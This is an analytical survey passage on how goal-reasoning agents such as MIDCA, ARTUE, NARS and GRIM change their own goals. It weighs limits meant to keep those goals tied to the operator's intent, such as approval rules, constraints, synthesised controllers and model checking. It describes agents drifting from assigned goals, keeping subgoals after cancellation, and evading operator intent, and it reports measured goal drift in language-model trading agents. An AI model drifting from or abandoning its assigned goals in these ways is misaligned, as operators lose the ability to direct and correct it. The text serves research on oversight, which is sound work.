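The group tested the transformations by having MIDCA stack simulated blocks into towers. Each block in a tower earned one point, and each mortared joint earned another. The original goals always called for mortar. The group compared an agent that could change a goal from a mortared tower to a plain one with an agent whose goals stayed fixed. The 260 runs varied the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The two agents scored the same when there was enough mortar. When mortar ran short, the agent that could change its goals kept scoring, while the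 other agent's score fell to zero.

A tower of four blocks shows why. It has three joints, so it can earn 4 + 3 = 7 points. With only one piece of mortar, the planner can't find a plan for the full goal, and the agent with fixed goals builds nothing. The other agent makes two of the joints plain, builds the tower and earns 4 + 1 = 5 points. It would earn 4 points even with no mortar. In general, a plain tower of n blocks earns n of 2n − 1 points, which is more than half.

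The scoring therefore guaranteed that an agent would score higher by giving up on mortar. The experiment is good evidence that the software works, but it could not have exposed a change of goal that an operator would reject. For example, an operator who needs a tower to bear weight may prefer no tower to a wobbly one. The fixed agent was also a weak comparison, since an agent that built only as many mortared towers as its supplies allowed would have scored some points too. Cox's group regards that kind of choice as similar to retraction. The experiment also tested a change of only one step up the tree, so the goals could not drift any further.

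MIDCA can make the change in either of two places. Designers can write it into the planner's methods, so that a check for mortar decides which branch the planner follows. This is quick, but it buries the change inside ordinary planning. Alternatively, the monitoring layer can make the change:

1. The planner fails, and the program's record of its own reasoning shows that there is no plan.
2. The monitoring layer detects the failure and adopts a goal of its own, which is that the planner should have an achievable goal.
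3. It transforms the old goal and puts the result on the agent's list.
4. The planner makes a plan for the new goal.

This takes more computation, but it gives an operator or a checking program one place to watch. The monitoring layer's own goal requires only that the new goal be achievable, and doing nothing is always achievable, so only the contents of Δ keep the new goal close to the old one.

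### What repeated changes can reach

Suppose designers sort everything a vehicle might track into a five-level tree, where each class above the bottom level splits into three, giving 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 classes from top to bottom. If the vehicle can change its goal only by generalising it, a goal about a bottom-level class can move up at most four times. The vehicle can therefore have at most five different goals over time, including the original.

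The agent can hold only five goals, but this limits its behaviour less than it seems to, because each generalisation makes the goal easier to satisfy. An agent whose goal concerns the class at the top can satisfy it by tracking something from any of the 81 bottom-level classes, so it may end up doing almost anything the tree describes.

If Δ also includes specialisation, the agent can go up one branch and come down another. It can then turn a goal about any bottom-level class into a goal about any of the other 80, in at most eight moves. It takes six to get from a patrol boat to a fishing boat:

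1. "Track a patrol boat" becomes "track a small naval vessel".
2. That becomes "track a naval vessel".
3. That becomes "track a vessel".
4. That becomes "track a commercial vessel".
5. That becomes "track a small commercial vessel".
6. That becomes "track a fishing boat".

The preconditions don't necessarily prevent this. Generalisation requires a shortage of resources, and specialisation requires a surplus. Suppose the patrol boat is too fast for the vehicle's battery. The vehicle generalises its goal to any small naval vessel, then to any naval vessel, but finds none it can keep up with, so it generalises again to any vessel. Slow vessels are common in the area, so it now has battery power to spare and specialises three times. Each specialisation must move the goal to a class below the current one, but any such class is allowed, regardless of where the goal began. The vehicle can therefore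 end up reporting on a cod-fishing boat when the operator wanted to know what a foreign navy was doing.

(Taken literally, one of the group's preconditions stops specialisation from ending at a bottom-level class. This is probably a slip, since the group calls specialisation the inverse of generalisation. Even with that precondition, the agent would get as far as small commercial vessels.)

Erosion can reduce a goal to almost nothing even without a tree. If each change cuts the area still to be surveyed by a tenth, the vehicle's target falls below half of the region after seven changes and below a tenth of it after 22.

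Free insertion removes the limit altogether. The other transformations that produce a new goal start from the old one, but insertion doesn't use the old goal, so its result need not resemble it. An agent that can also retract goals can switch to any goal it can represent by deleting the old one and inserting the new one, regardless of the shape of the tree.

Designers can't simply remove insertion from the list of permitted changes. The simulated ship ARTUE needed it to add the rescue to its goals. Cox's group also counts adopting a subgoal as insertion, so a vehicle that couldn't insert goals couldn't plan a stop for fuel. One compromise is to let the agent insert only subgoals that lapse when their parent goals do, plus goals from a list the designers approved. This would restore a limit, but ARTUE could rescue people only if rescue were on the approved list.

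A program that enforces such a rule has to check the content of the goals. MIDCA's monitoring layer makes even a modest transformation by retracting the old goal and inserting the new one. A log of additions and deletions alone would not show whether the agent had decided to build the tower with less mortar or abandoned it for an unrelated goal.

### Rules that refer back to the original goal

Designers could cap the total number of moves. From one bottom-level class, the vehicle can reach 3 bottom-level classes (including the original) in two moves, 9 in four, 27 in six, and all 81 in eight. A cap of five therefore keeps it away from fishing boats, as long as it can't insert goals. But legitimate changes also count toward the cap. A vehicle that makes five sensible changes in its first week is stuck with its latest goal for the rest of the mission, even if returning to the original would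 now be better. The cap also depends on how finely the designers divided the tree. Without the two classes of small vessels, the fishing boat would be only four moves away.

Another option is to limit how many moves in the tree the current goal can be from the original. Within that limit, the agent can change its goal any number of times, and it can always return to the original. This avoids a weakness in Kondrakunta and colleagues' definition of goal change as a switch to a similar goal with the smallest possible difference. Such small changes can add up, and six of them lead from the patrol boat to the fishing boat.

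The agent would have to keep a record of its original goal, and the designers would need a measure of distance that reflects what matters to the operator. An enemy patrol boat and an allied one may be neighbours in the tree, yet the operator may care about that difference more than any other. A delivery and a rescue may not belong to the same tree. Unless somebody defines the distance between them, the agent can't tell whether it may switch from one to the other.

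Designers can apply a stricter test by requiring the old goal to logically imply the new one, so that every way of achieving the old goal also achieves the new one. The agent may change "build a mortared tower" to "build a tower", because a mortared tower is also a tower. It may not change "track a vessel" to "track a commercial vessel", because the vessel it tracks might not be commercial. If the original goal implies the second and the second implies the third, the original also implies the third, so the agent needs to compare each new goal only with the one before.

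But the test lets the agent give up its goal entirely, because any goal implies the empty goal. The agent may also still weaken "track a patrol boat" to "track a vessel" and then follow a fishing boat. Requiring instead that the new goal imply the old one would prevent this weakening, but then the agent could never replace an impossible goal with a possible one, which is why Cox's group wanted transformations. Both versions would also forbid the change in the group's military example, because securing one place neither implies nor follows from securing the place next to it.

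An operator could partly solve this problem by stating a minimum goal. The original goal would have to imply any new goal, and the new goal would have to imply the minimum. If the minimum is "track a naval vessel", the vehicle can choose between tracking the patrol boat, a small naval vessel or any naval vessel, and it stops if it can't track any of them. But the operator has to think of a second goal for every assignment and decide in advance when failure is better than a substitute.

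Designers can also let the agent leave its original goal on condition that it returns. The simulated car in Aha's 2013 collection did this when it skidded on ice. It also learned to treat ice as a hazard and drove around the next patch, so it didn't have to suspend its route again. This rule gives the agent the most freedom in an emergency because it limits how long the agent may leave its goal but not how much the temporary goal may differ from it.

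The rule works well for a skid because regained traction is a clear sign that the emergency is over. It works less well if nobody can specify when the agent should return to its earlier goal, or if the condition for returning never arises. An agent that builds plain towers until more mortar arrives may build them forever. Sometimes the agent should not return at all, for example when the battle has moved away from the town centre.

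The table compares what each rule would permit, with a limit of five moves in the first two rows:

| Rule | Mortared tower to plain tower | Patrol boat to fishing boat | Delivery to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total moves | yes, until the moves run out | only by insertion | only by insertion |
| Limit on distance from the original | yes | no | depends on how somebody defines the distance |
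| Old goal must imply the new one | yes | no, but "track a vessel" is possible | no |
| Keep the original and return to it | yes, until mortar arrives | yes, for a time | yes, for a time |

A rule can reliably permit the rescue and forbid the fishing boat only if the designer has already decided which of the two the operator would accept. The designer can build that decision into the distances or into the list of insertable goals.

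### Choosing among permitted changes

When Δ permits several changes at once, the agent still has to choose. Kondrakunta and colleagues give it a procedure for surprises that affect it badly. The agent first estimates whether the surprise does much harm to its goals or its physical condition, and whether it is likely to recur often. It also estimates whether it has enough resources, which means enough to achieve more than 85% of its goals. It then applies these rules in order:

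1. If any of the effects is high and resources are sufficient, formulate a new goal.
2. If all the effects are low and resources are sufficient, compare the goal it would get by selecting another from its list with the one it would get by changing its current goal. If they are of different types, put crisis goals before preservation goals, and preservation goals before achievement goals.
3. If they are of the same type, choose the one that uses fewer resources.

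In their example, a simulated underwater vehicle is looking for places where fish gather, in an area divided into 25 cells. A remora, a fish that clings to larger bodies, attaches itself to the vehicle, slows it down and chips its paint. The vehicle rates the harm as high, so it formulates the goal of gliding backwards to free itself, then finishes surveying the cell. Next, a blockade stops it from entering a neighbouring cell. It rates the effects as low and selects another cell instead of stopping to inspect the blockade. (This contradicts the written procedure, which treats any surprise the agent has not met before as high-risk. This was the vehicle's first blockade, so it should have stopped.)

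Kondrakunta and colleagues compared four agents in 300 marine trials. One ignored surprises, one worked in a world without any, one chose between operations at random, and one used the rules. The agent that used the rules gradually caught up with the one that faced no surprises. The random agent did better than the one that ignored surprises, but poor choices eventually left it without resources. The agents ranked in the same order in a tower-building world with a thief and an arsonist, where each had 2,000 trials.

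Only the agents' initial goals counted towards the score, so an agent could not gain by inventing easy goals. This makes the results fair evidence that well-chosen goal operations help with assigned work. The results also show how much a list of permitted operations leaves for the agent to decide. The random agent and the agent with the rules chose from the same kinds of operation, so the difference in their results came from how they chose.

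The rules would need work before they could limit how far an agent's goals can change. The rule for serious harm requires the agent to formulate a new goal but does not restrict what that goal may be. Assigned goals count as achievement goals, so they rank below any crisis or preservation goal. Experts also have to set several thresholds by hand, including how much damage counts as high.

All three rules also require sufficient resources, so none covers the mortar shortage for which the group had tested goal change. Kondrakunta and colleagues present these as only some of their rules, and for shortages they suggest another rule, delegating the goal to a different agent. A lone vehicle has no other agent to delegate to. If there is another agent, it may have a different Δ, and the operator would also have to know that agent's list to predict how the goal could change.

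## Can some limits hold whichever goal the agent picks?

A designer who can't say in advance which goals are acceptable can let the agent choose its goals and limit how it pursues any of them. An underwater vehicle might survey a region, follow a ship or go home, but it must always stay out of the shipping lane. Such a constraint restricts the function β only indirectly, since β may return any goal, but the agent can act on that goal only if some plan for achieving it respects the constraint.

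### Conditions to protect and conditions to restore

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave planners constraints of this kind. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, which takes priority over human orders. In one of their examples, a program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The goal was fine, but the person who gave it hadn't mentioned the files.

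Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint. Under dont-disturb(C), the agent may never make the condition C false. Under restore(C), it may make C false for a while but must make it true again before it finishes. A user could protect files from the disk program with

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f still exists)

where f stands for any file. The user could add restore(f is compressed), so that the program recompresses any files it has opened.

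Both constraints take the moment when the agent receives its command as their starting point. Write W₀ for the world at that moment and Wⱼ for the world after the j-th action of a plan with n actions. For each file separately, the plan must meet these conditions:

dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, it also holds in W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ

restore(C): if C holds in W₀, it also holds in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false

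The agent is therefore responsible only for damage it adds. Dont-disturb constraints can also never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore constraint. If the program can free disk space only by deleting files that aren't on tape, it must refuse. If it can obey a command only by leaving a file uncompressed, it still obeys.

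The planner checks the constraints whenever it considers adding an action to a plan. If an effect of the action might violate a dont-disturb constraint, the planner has four options:

- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they don't arise.
- **Evade:** the planner makes another part of the condition true, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
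- **Refuse:** the planner rejects the action and looks for another.

These checks are fast because the time for each one grows only with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni also considered making the agent prove, in a general temporal logic, that each action was harmless, but judged that computationally intractable.

Their planner handles one command at a time, so it avoids a problem that arises when an agent changes its own goals. Suppose the program uncompresses 100 files to search them, then adopts a new goal before recompressing them. If the new goal counts as a fresh start, the files count as having been uncompressed originally, and the program no longer has to restore them. It could leave its changes in place at every change of goal without breaking any constraint. The designer can prevent this by keeping the old starting point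 for restore constraints. For dont-disturb constraints, a fresh start is better because it also protects files people have created since the old starting point.

Neither kind of constraint would have sent ARTUE, the simulated ship, to rescue people from a sinking vessel, because sailing past would not have caused the sinking. Weld and Etzioni discuss extending their constraints so that an agent also prevents harm caused by others. They warn that such an agent might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

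### Constraints that belong to a goal

*Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, a 2014 paper by Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, proposed the goal lifecycle, in which an agent formulates a goal, selects it, generates possible plans, commits to one and carries it out. Each goal has its own constraints. Aha calls a goal g together with its set of constraints C a goal node, written (g, C). An operator may supply some constraints, such as a deadline or a maximum depth, and the agent adds others as it works out how to pursue the goal. Hard constraints must hold at all times, while soft ones should hold if possible.

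Roberts and colleagues illustrate what happens next with a vehicle travelling between two points. A corridor around the expected path is a soft constraint, and a larger box around the corridor is a hard one. An unexpected current pushes the vehicle out of the corridor and towards the edge of the box. The agent can respond in several ways:

1. It can adjust its expectations, for example by widening the corridor.
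2. It can repair the plan, perhaps by allowing more time.
3. It can make a new plan for the same goal.
4. It can defer the goal until conditions improve.
5. It can abandon the goal and formulate another.

It may also drop a goal at any stage before finishing it. Widening the corridor is the mildest response on the list, but the agent will then ignore deviations that fall within the new limits.

The fifth response matters most for a designer who wants limits to outlast a change of goal. Constraints in a goal node belong to that goal. When the agent formulates another goal, it defines a new set of constraints, and the definition of that step doesn't require it to copy any of the old ones. For example, an operator might tell a vehicle to survey a region without going below 50 metres. If the vehicle abandons the survey to follow a ship, it could dive to 80 metres without violating any constraint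 on its new goal. To prevent this, the designer has to add the depth limit to every new goal or store it somewhere that changes of goal can't affect.

### Putting the constraints in the controller

The Situated Decision Process, which Aha's group designed for disaster relief, puts constraints in each vehicle's controller, below the level at which the system chooses goals. An operator uses it to direct a team of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles that survey damage and look for survivors. It works as follows:

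1. The operator sends commands, which consist of goals with constraints.
2. A program called the mission manager consults a network of goals supplied by an expert. It selects a goal, generates plans for it, commits to one and draws up a schedule.
3. A coordination manager interprets the schedule, and a team executive assigns the resulting commands to individual vehicles.
4. Each vehicle carries out its command using a finite state automaton, which is a controller with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

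A program synthesises the automaton from a specification in a restricted form of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must always, eventually or never happen. The program treats the task as a game between the vehicle and an adversary that controls the environment, and looks for a controller that satisfies the specification whatever the adversary does within the rules.

The specification has the form

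(Iₑ and Sₑ and Rₑ) implies (Iᵥ and Sᵥ and Rᵥ)

where e stands for the environment and v for the vehicle. I describes the initial state. S contains safety constraints, which limit how the state may change from one step to the next. R contains recurring goals, which must come true again and again without end. In an invented example, an aircraft surveys an airport after an earthquake:

| | Assumed about the environment | Guaranteed about the aircraft |
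|---|---|---|
| Initial state | the weather is clear | it is at its base |
| Safety constraints | a storm never begins without a warning one step earlier | it never enters the airspace over the hospital |
| Recurring goals | clear weather always returns | it keeps returning to each runway |

The recurring goals prevent the controller from being safe but useless. Without them, an aircraft that never left its base would satisfy the specification.

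The controller also uses health sensors to check whether the vehicle is fit to pursue a goal, for example whether it has enough fuel to reach the survey area. If a check fails, the controller switches to a fallback behaviour, such as landing or returning to base for fuel. The designers chose this change of goal beforehand, and it takes effect whichever goal the mission manager has picked. They therefore have to consider where a check might fail, because an aircraft that can land safely in a field could be lost if it landed in floodwater.

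This division of labour leaves the mission manager fairly free to choose goals. The operator's commands and the expert's network narrow its choice, but the formal guarantee covers only how the vehicles carry out their commands, so a vehicle can meet its specification while surveying the wrong building.

GRIM, the program that searched an airport and two office buildings in simulation, is a variant of this system. For the airport, it compared plans that used one vehicle or two, at normal or high speed. It sets two limits on the remaining search path, one for the goal and one for the chosen plan. If the search violates the goal's limit, GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. If the search only falls outside the range expected of the plan, GRIM tries to repair the plan or make a new one.

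Aha's group tested these repair strategies in an ablation study, which compares a program with versions that lack some of its parts. The strategies improved GRIM's performance and let it complete more goals when conditions were uncertain and changing. Aha gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The study is also evidence about the value of flexibility, not constraints, since completing more searches doesn't show that the vehicles' guarantees would hold if a sensor failed or an assumption were false.

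### Checking a plan before acting on it

A system can also check each plan or goal before the vehicle acts on it. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach to determine whether a property holds. The planning system uses the checker to test whether the vehicle can reach a state in which, for instance, it has finished its survey. If it can, the checker returns a sequence of actions that leads there, which becomes the plan. The checker can also find the shortest sequence, or the one with the highest reward or lowest penalty.

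The same method can limit the agent's goals. When a new goal comes up during a mission, the checker can test whether it conflicts with the existing ones, and the system can then select a compatible set. Designers can also check that the planning model never produces a plan leading to an event they want to rule out. This gives stronger assurance than a few dozen successful trials because the search covers every case in the model. Bride and colleagues demonstrated the approach in a simulation of a REMUS-100 underwater vehicle surveying two areas.

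The assurance still applies only to the model. In one of their examples, a condition allows the vehicle to visit each location only once. If it had to return to a location, a checker using that model would find no plan, although a real vehicle could turn round. This mistake would only waste an opportunity. It would be more dangerous if the model left out a current that could carry the vehicle into a shipping lane, because the checker would then approve a plan that ends in a collision.

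Compatibility is also a weak test of whether an operator would want a goal. Following a fishing boat may be compatible with a survey and still waste battery power. When two goals conflict, the conflict doesn't determine which one to keep, so designers who want the operator's goal to take priority must also build in that rule.

### Dropping goals that lack approval

Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes rules with which an agent checks itself while it runs. One of them applies the same test to every goal. Its condition is

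goal(G), not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)

and its reaction is drop(G). Read literally, the condition covers any goal that lacks either the designer's specification or the user's approval, so a goal needs both to survive. Costantini's explanation is looser and could suggest that one of the two is enough. The readings differ in half of the possible cases:

| Designer specified it | User approved it | The condition as written | The looser reading |
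|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | keep | keep |
| yes | no | drop | keep |
| no | yes | drop | keep |
| no | no | drop | drop |

The rule also contains a slip. Costantini puts ALWAYS before the condition, but by her definition the reaction occurs when the statement fails. The agent would then drop a goal that has both the specification and the approval, which is the opposite of what she intends. A neighbouring rule about retrying unfinished goals correctly puts NEVER before the situation that calls for a reaction. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER in this rule makes it work as the third column shows.

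In that form the rule is so strict that the user can't give the agent a new kind of goal unless the designer has provided for it. If ARTUE's designers hadn't specified rescues, ARTUE would have to drop the rescue even if its operator asked it to continue. A vehicle out of contact would have to drop any new goal, however sensible, unless the user had approved it in advance. Under the looser reading, the vehicle could pursue any goal its designers had specified, and the operator couldn't stop it by withholding approval.

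The agent checks such rules at intervals, every ten minutes in Costantini's example of an office heating system. At that interval, an unapproved goal could last almost ten minutes, long enough for a vehicle to do something it can't undo. Costantini recognises this problem for rules about limited resources, and suggests checking more often or setting the threshold with a margin. A margin doesn't help with approval, because a goal is either approved or not.

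Costantini's framework offers a better tool for this, a rule the agent must satisfy before it may act or pursue an objective. A designer could use this rule to keep out unapproved goals, and use the periodic check to catch goals that have since lost their approval. The programmer would still have to write the code for dropping a goal, including what happens to an action already under way. Otherwise, a vehicle could delete "follow the ship" from its list but keep following the ship because its engine is still running.

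### What the guarantees depend on

A constraint protects only what its author thought to specify. The disk program is not allowed to delete a file that isn't on tape, but it could empty the file instead. The user would lose the data, but the program would still satisfy the constraint because the file would exist. A second constraint protecting the file's contents would prevent this, if someone noticed the problem in time.

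Guarantees also depend on assumptions about the world. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything relevant, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world, and they leave open how to relax these assumptions. A specification for a synthesised controller can allow for a changing environment, but only within stated limits. It requires that if the environment stays within those limits, the controller behaves as specified, so it is automatically satisfied when the environment breaks them. If a storm strikes the airport without the expected warning, the aircraft could fly over the hospital and still satisfy the specification. The controller might behave sensibly anyway, but the proof no longer ensures it.

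Even when every assumption is true, the controller depends on what the vehicle senses. A specification might require the vehicle to stay inside the survey region, but the controller can use only the software's estimate of the vehicle's position. This weakness was behind the unreported fault in the Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle, which strayed off course when its control software could no longer track its motion.

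That vehicle had no synthesised controller, but one would probably not have helped. Suppose the software misjudges the heading by 10 degrees. After an hour at its top speed of about 2 metres per second, the vehicle is about 1.25 kilometres from its estimated position. As long as the estimate lies inside the region, nothing prompts a controller that relies on it to turn back. Nothing prompts the goal-reasoning agent to intervene either, because it checks for differences between expected and observed positions, and both are on the planned path.

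The group suggested that more robust goal selection might mitigate such failures, but it could do so only if the agent had some sign of trouble. The vehicle could surface for a satellite fix or compare the measured seabed depth with a chart. A health check could then make it stop when the two sources disagreed, though the designers would have to decide how often to check, since checking takes time and battery power.

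According to Aha, synthesis also becomes intractable for large teams, because the computation grows with the square of the number of goals. The number of possible situations grows even faster. If five yes-or-no facts describe each vehicle, one vehicle has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, but ten vehicles together have 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

GRIM reduces the work by assigning missions to the vehicles before it synthesises their controllers, which makes each specification smaller. However, a guarantee about each vehicle does not cover the team as a whole, because each controller treats the other vehicles as part of its environment. Two aircraft could each satisfy their own specification until they collide, unless the designers included assumptions about how the other aircraft would move and made sure those assumptions held.

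## Do these bounds stop goals from drifting?

An aircraft can obey every constraint in its controller while its goals drift steadily away from the ones its operator assigned. None of the experiments on classical agents measured this drift, so we can only reason about how well the bounds prevent it. Researchers have been measuring drift directly in language-model agents since 2025.

Drift is hard to tell apart from sensible adaptation. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no accepted criterion for separating the two. An agent that reorders its priorities because of new intelligence is adapting, while one that pursues a wrong interpretation of the operator's intent is drifting. Both may look the same from outside. For example, if a vehicle leaves its survey and follows a ship, only someone who knows what the operator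 wanted can tell whether it adapted or drifted.

### Four ways for a goal to drift

Small permitted changes can add up. One of the Friday assistants repeatedly delayed a meeting by five minutes. Each delay followed a learned rule, but together they postponed the meeting by about four hours. Similarly, six permitted changes could take an underwater vehicle from tracking a patrol boat to tracking a fishing boat.

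A wrong explanation can also make goals drift. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, by Paisner, Cox and colleagues, describes how MIDCA bases a new goal on its explanation of a problem. If the explanation is wrong, the goal addresses a problem that the agent doesn't have. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that stops moving, either because it is stuck in mud or because something in it has broken. If the vehicle concludes that it is stuck in mud, it backs out and plans a route around the spot. If the real cause is a failing motor, it will avoid good ground. One such mistake causes a sudden change rather than a gradual drift, but the false belief stays in the vehicle's map. After a dozen breakdowns, the map might show mud across half the region, and the vehicle would seem to have a good reason to give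 up the survey.

A subgoal can also persist after the goal it served is dropped. Pei Wang calls this goal alienation in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. It is normal in NARS, the reasoning system he designed, because NARS processes each derived goal independently of its parent. Suppose a ship blocks the vehicle's survey region, and the vehicle derives the subgoal of following the ship to find out when the way is clear. If the operator then cancels the survey, a vehicle running NARS may keep following the ship. Even if the survey is still planned, pursuing the subgoal could prevent it by using up the battery the survey needs.

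The arithmetic in NARS shows how this happens. The system gives each candidate goal a desirability

d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

where f measures how far the evidence favours the goal and c measures how much evidence there is. It pursues the goal when d exceeds a threshold, say 0.7. With invented numbers, deriving "follow the ship" once might give f = 1 and c = 0.3, so d = 0.65 and the vehicle does nothing. After several derivations c might reach 0.8, which makes d = 0.9. All of that evidence came from the survey, but cancelling the survey doesn't automatically remove it. (Low-priority goals do drop out of the system over time, so a detached goal need not last for ever.)

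Wang thinks designers should accept this. An agent with limited memory can't always record which goal produced which, and another goal may still need the subgoal. He also argues that giving the agent benign top-level goals doesn't solve the problem, because it derives subgoals from beliefs that only summarise its experience and may be false. In his view, an agent allowed only subgoals it can prove consistent with its original goals would have no intelligence at all.

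Wang's argument about benign top goals is sound, but his argument about memory depends on the size of the system. A vehicle with a dozen goals can store a link from each subgoal to its parent using almost no memory. Wang also points out that people enjoy art, music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served. This is good for people, but few operators want a survey vehicle to start following ships for its own sake.

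Finally, learning can alter the rules an agent uses to choose goals. T-ARTUE, for example, might learn to seek shelter partly because of where a helicopter was. Learning changes the function β itself, while small changes, wrong explanations and detached subgoals affect only the goal g. The agent may then respond to the same situation differently in its tenth week than in its first, and the designers will have tested a different β before launch.

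### Why the agent does not notice

Goal-driven autonomy begins by detecting discrepancies, but this step doesn't check for goal drift. The agent compares the world with what its plan led it to expect, without comparing its goal with what the operator wants.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe several kinds of expectation. The simplest covers only the effects of the last action and the conditions for the next one. The most economical covers just what the rest of the plan still needs, which the agent works out backwards from the goal. For a plan with n actions, write Rᵢ for the conditions that must hold after action i:

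Rₙ = g

Rᵢ₋₁ = (Rᵢ without what action i brings about) together with the preconditions of action i

Suppose the vehicle's goal has drifted from the patrol boat to the fishing boat, so g is now "be within 200 metres of the fishing boat". The last action is to approach the fishing boat, which requires it to be in sonar range. The agent checks this and finds no discrepancy if the fishing boat is in range. The patrol boat is not part of the calculation, because the agent starts from its current goal.

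A wrong explanation can go undetected in a similar way. Suppose a vehicle mistakes a friendly ship's sonar for a hostile ship's and plans a retreat to a safe point. It arrives as expected, so its arrival doesn't reveal the mistake.

Checking for discrepancies can also cause drift. Some agents compare the whole state of the world with the state they predicted, so they react even to irrelevant differences, such as mud far from their route. Each false alarm gives the agent another chance to change its goal. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, deciding when a discrepancy needs no new goal is an open problem.

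Some expectations apply to the agent's own reasoning. One requires the agent to produce an explanation whenever it detects a discrepancy. This would catch a vehicle that could not explain why it had stopped, but any explanation would meet the requirement, even a wrong one. A designer could add an expectation that the current goal still serves the operator. But human experts have to supply such expectations, so someone would again have to write down what the operator wants.

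### Setting the bounds against the four routes

Since the agent's own monitoring doesn't catch drift, the bounds have to prevent it. The table gives the protection that each offers when it works as designed:

| Bound | Small changes | Wrong explanation | Detached subgoal | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | if the operator compares each goal with the original | if the operator knows the real cause | no | stops goals that look wrong, not faulty rules |
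| Withdrawal only by the requester | yes | yes, unless beliefs can suspend a goal | no | yes |
| Hierarchy | only at the fixed levels | no | if subgoals lapse with their parents | if learning can't alter the ranking |
| List of permitted changes | if the rules refer to the original goal | limits which wrong goals are possible | no | limits the options, not the choice |
| Fixed constraints | limit the harm | limit the harm, if the sensors work | limit the harm | limit the harm, if learning can't alter them |

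An operator who has to approve each change sees one reasonable step at a time, such as widening "naval vessel" to "vessel". Showing the original goal beside every request would help. But small changes produce many requests, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests went on. Approval works better against a wrong explanation when the operator has other information, for instance that the sonar belongs to a friendly ship. It does nothing about a detached subgoal, because the agent asked permission when it began to follow the ship and has no change of goal to ask about when the survey ends. With learned rules, the operator can refuse a goal that looks wrong, but would have had little reason to refuse T-ARTUE's decision to seek shelter, which looked right.

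The rule that only the requester can withdraw a goal gives the strongest protection in the table, because it takes the decision away from the agent. The agent can't alter a goal in small steps, or replace one because of a false belief or a newly learned rule. In Shapiro and Brewka's version, however, a false belief that the survey is impossible suspends it. The rule doesn't cover subgoals, because nobody requested them. It also has a serious drawback, since a ship that followed it strictly would never have stopped to rescue anyone.

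A goal hierarchy keeps its upper levels fixed, so "defend the fleet" remains while the missions and tactics beneath it may change. It doesn't protect against a wrong explanation, because the agent uses the same mistaken beliefs to judge whether a new goal serves the higher one. An agent that believes in an imaginary enemy will judge that retreating protects the vehicle. A hierarchy does prevent detached subgoals if each subgoal is stored with its parent and dropped when the parent is dropped, as Khan and Lespérance suggest, but a subgoal can still obstruct a parent that remains active. Learning can't change a strict ranking that designers have fixed in the code. If the agent instead learned the weights in a scheme like M-ARTUE's, the operator's goals could lose priority while remaining on the list.

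A list of permitted changes allows small changes, so it stops them from adding up only if its rules refer back to the original goal. If the list excludes free insertion, even a mistaken new goal stays related to the old one. But the list's preconditions also depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that miscounts its mortar may give up on mortared towers for no reason. The list also doesn't make the agent drop detached subgoals, because it covers only what the agent may change. A learned rule can pick only from the list, but its choice still matters a lot, as the poor results of Kondrakunta and colleagues' random agent suggest.

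Fixed constraints don't govern goals, so a vehicle that must stay out of the shipping lane can still follow a fishing boat for a month outside it. If a faulty sensor caused the wrong explanation, the constraint may fail at the same time, because the controller relies on the same sensor. Learning is a threat only if it can change the constraints. Wilson and Aha avoided this problem by not letting their vehicles learn new ways of choosing goals while at sea.

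A designer could handle most of the cases in the table by letting only the requester withdraw assigned goals and making every subgoal end when its parent goal ends. Even then, the agent could derive a bad subgoal from a false belief, and it could not respond to an emergency that nobody had asked it to handle.

### Measuring drift in language-model agents

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) set a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each trading quarter, the agent read news and emails and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The news and emails pushed towards the opposite goal but never told the agent to adopt it. The drift score was how much this pressure reduced the share of the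 budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

They tested four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. All of them drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, as a human manager who kept getting such emails might also wonder whether the fund's purpose had changed.

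Another experiment tested something similar to Wang's detached subgoals. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some of the stocks it already held. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

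To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. They suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. They call this result only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test also scores an agent that imitates the strings as having drifted completely, because the agent can't use its tools, even though it isn't pursuing any other goal.

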